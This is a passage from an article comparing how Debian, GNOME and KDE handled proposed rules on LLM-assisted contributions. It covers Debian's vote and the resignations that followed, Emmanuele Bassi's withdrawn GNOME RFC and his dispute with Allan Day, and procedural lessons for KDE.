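The secret ballot mattered to Raphaël Hertzog (*Debian's General Resolution on AI and LLM*, 2026), who had friends on every side and twice hesitated to publish his thoughts for fear of damaging those friendships. He would have made LLMs disappear if he could, but he also wanted a result that would not divide Debian too deeply or put off newcomers with a choice that might be hard to defend later. His dislike of the technology did not determine which rule he thought best. The same may be true of many critics inside KDE, but it would not be visible in a petition only on whether to ban AI.

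It's FOSS's *Debian AI Vote has Divided the Community* reported that Antoine Le Gonidec resigned after the vote, writing that he was "no longer willing to be seen as a part of Debian" under the new rules. He had seconded four of the options that opposed LLM use, so he had ample chance to make his case, but he would not accept a result he considered immoral. Some users on social media called the distribution "Slopian" or talked about switching to another system.

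A rule that only current members may speak would silence thoughtful former members like Joey Hess as well as the trolls. Hess had joined Debian thirty years earlier and left after eighteen, so he could no longer vote. He wrote debhelper, a tool that reduced the long, repetitive files in Debian's packages to a few lines. In *Debian and the sirens*, Hess (2026) wrote that if he had had an LLM back then, he thought he might have let it generate the long files instead, and nobody would have had a reason to simplify them. None of the eight options made this argument. Hess waited until the vote was over to publish it because he no longer thought it his place to steer Debian.

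The decision also gave reviewers little help. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* pointed out that they still have only the code change itself to go on, as they did a year ago. Debian now has an answer for people who ask about its policy, as Lahtinen wanted for KDE. But it has less of the "cover" that Graham wanted for maintainers, because the winning text doesn't give them permission to close slop unread.

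### GNOME's withdrawn proposal

Bassi had spent much of 2026 on AI rules he would rather not have had to think about. After writing one for GTK, the toolkit on which GNOME builds its programs, he proposed a rule for GNOME on 19 November. He used GNOME's RFC process, in which someone publishes a proposal, members of the GNOME Foundation comment, and the author revises it. ("RFC" stands for "request for comments", and the Foundation is the non-profit that supports GNOME.)

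Bassi's proposed rule would have barred contributors to GNOME projects from using LLMs in public but allowed private use. Any project could have replaced this default with its own policy. KDE's wiki page also leaves the decision to each project, but its default is the opposite. Bassi's proposal was milder than the ban Petridis had wanted in September, and Bassi took some comfort that it annoyed both sides.

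He generally preferred to work with a small group first, because he got less venting and quicker, more useful comments. But he thought open discussion also had its uses, and after a year of repetitive arguments in GNOME's chat rooms he decided to force a public debate. He said he had expected at least 90% of the reactions, including anger from people who use LLMs, and had even half expected a manager at some company to hint that the company might withdraw resources from GNOME.

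Bassi had not expected a comment from Allan Day, the Foundation's interim executive director. As Bassi understood it, Day told him he should have asked the community before opening the RFC, and especially the advisory board, whose members support GNOME and might take their resources elsewhere. Bassi replied that the board's role is to advise and that nobody needs its permission. Someone else then complained that the proposal had fractured the community and came too early. This angered Bassi because the community had been fracturing for a year. He withdrew the proposal and took a break from GNOME.

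Day (2026) gave his side in *On the AI RFC* on 7 December. He said he had commented as an ordinary Foundation member and had asked for consideration of the effect on corporate support, more active consultation of the community, and more examples from other projects. He wanted companies' views to inform the RFC and did not mean to overrule it. The Foundation had no position on the policy, and Day called the suggestion that his employer, Red Hat, had given him orders "entirely false".

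Bassi had only raised the possibility of such orders and offered no evidence for it, so Day's denial should be believed. But a warning about sponsors from the person who runs the Foundation carries weight even if he is speaking for himself. Day accepted this, writing that "you can never fully swap hats", and apologised.

He also wrote that volunteers had stepped back over the dispute, though he didn't say how many. This was the opposite of what he had wanted, and he asked them to reconsider. The loss of Bassi alone was serious. *Эммануэль Басси покидает GNOME* (yorshka, 2026), a 30 November report on a Russian Linux site, described him as the main or only developer of many GNOME components and said he was looking for people to take over several of them, including json-glib and libgweather. It listed the failure of his proposal among his reasons for leaving, along with burnout and junk merge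 requests. Bassi himself wrote that Day's comment had stopped him, and that neither the opposition nor the lack of consensus had driven him away.

### How much this says about KDE

GNOME's experience weakens the idea that KDE could have avoided trouble by keeping strangers out of the discussion. The comments that hurt Bassi most came from people with recognised roles in GNOME. Limiting a discussion to contributors also doesn't exclude outside interests, because some contributors work for companies, including Graham's own. That is no reason to distrust him, but if KDE restricts a debate to people who do the work, it should ask them to say who pays for that work.

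KDE could copy two things from Debian without adopting a constitution. The first is a timetable. Debian's developers had three weeks to discuss the options and two more to vote, while KDE's contributors had about two days at most before the lock. The second is a choice of texts. Someone who wanted KDE to ban LLMs could only argue against Graham's draft, and Graham regarded that argument as off topic. In Debian, the same person could have written a ban and looked for other developers to second it.

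Debian's result is a poor guide to how KDE's contributors would vote. Debian mostly packages programs that other people write, so its developers could have banned LLMs from their own work and still distributed plenty of LLM-written code. A ban at KDE would apply to the programs themselves. That might make it more attractive to people who want Plasma free of AI, and harder on developers like Jin Liu.

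The cases also cannot show which procedure drives away the fewest people. Debian and GNOME both lost contributors, but nobody has published a count, and a resignation letter is easier to notice than a maintainer who gradually stops reviewing because of slop. Graham did not report any departures from KDE over his draft. This may favour withdrawing the draft, or KDE may simply not have made a decision yet that anyone could resign over.

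If KDE wanted to hold a vote, it would first have to decide who could vote. KDE e.V. has a list of members, but the association does not normally set the rules on code. A list of people with developer accounts would better match those doing the work and would include some translators, but it might leave out members of the promotion team, who have to answer the public's questions about KDE's rules.
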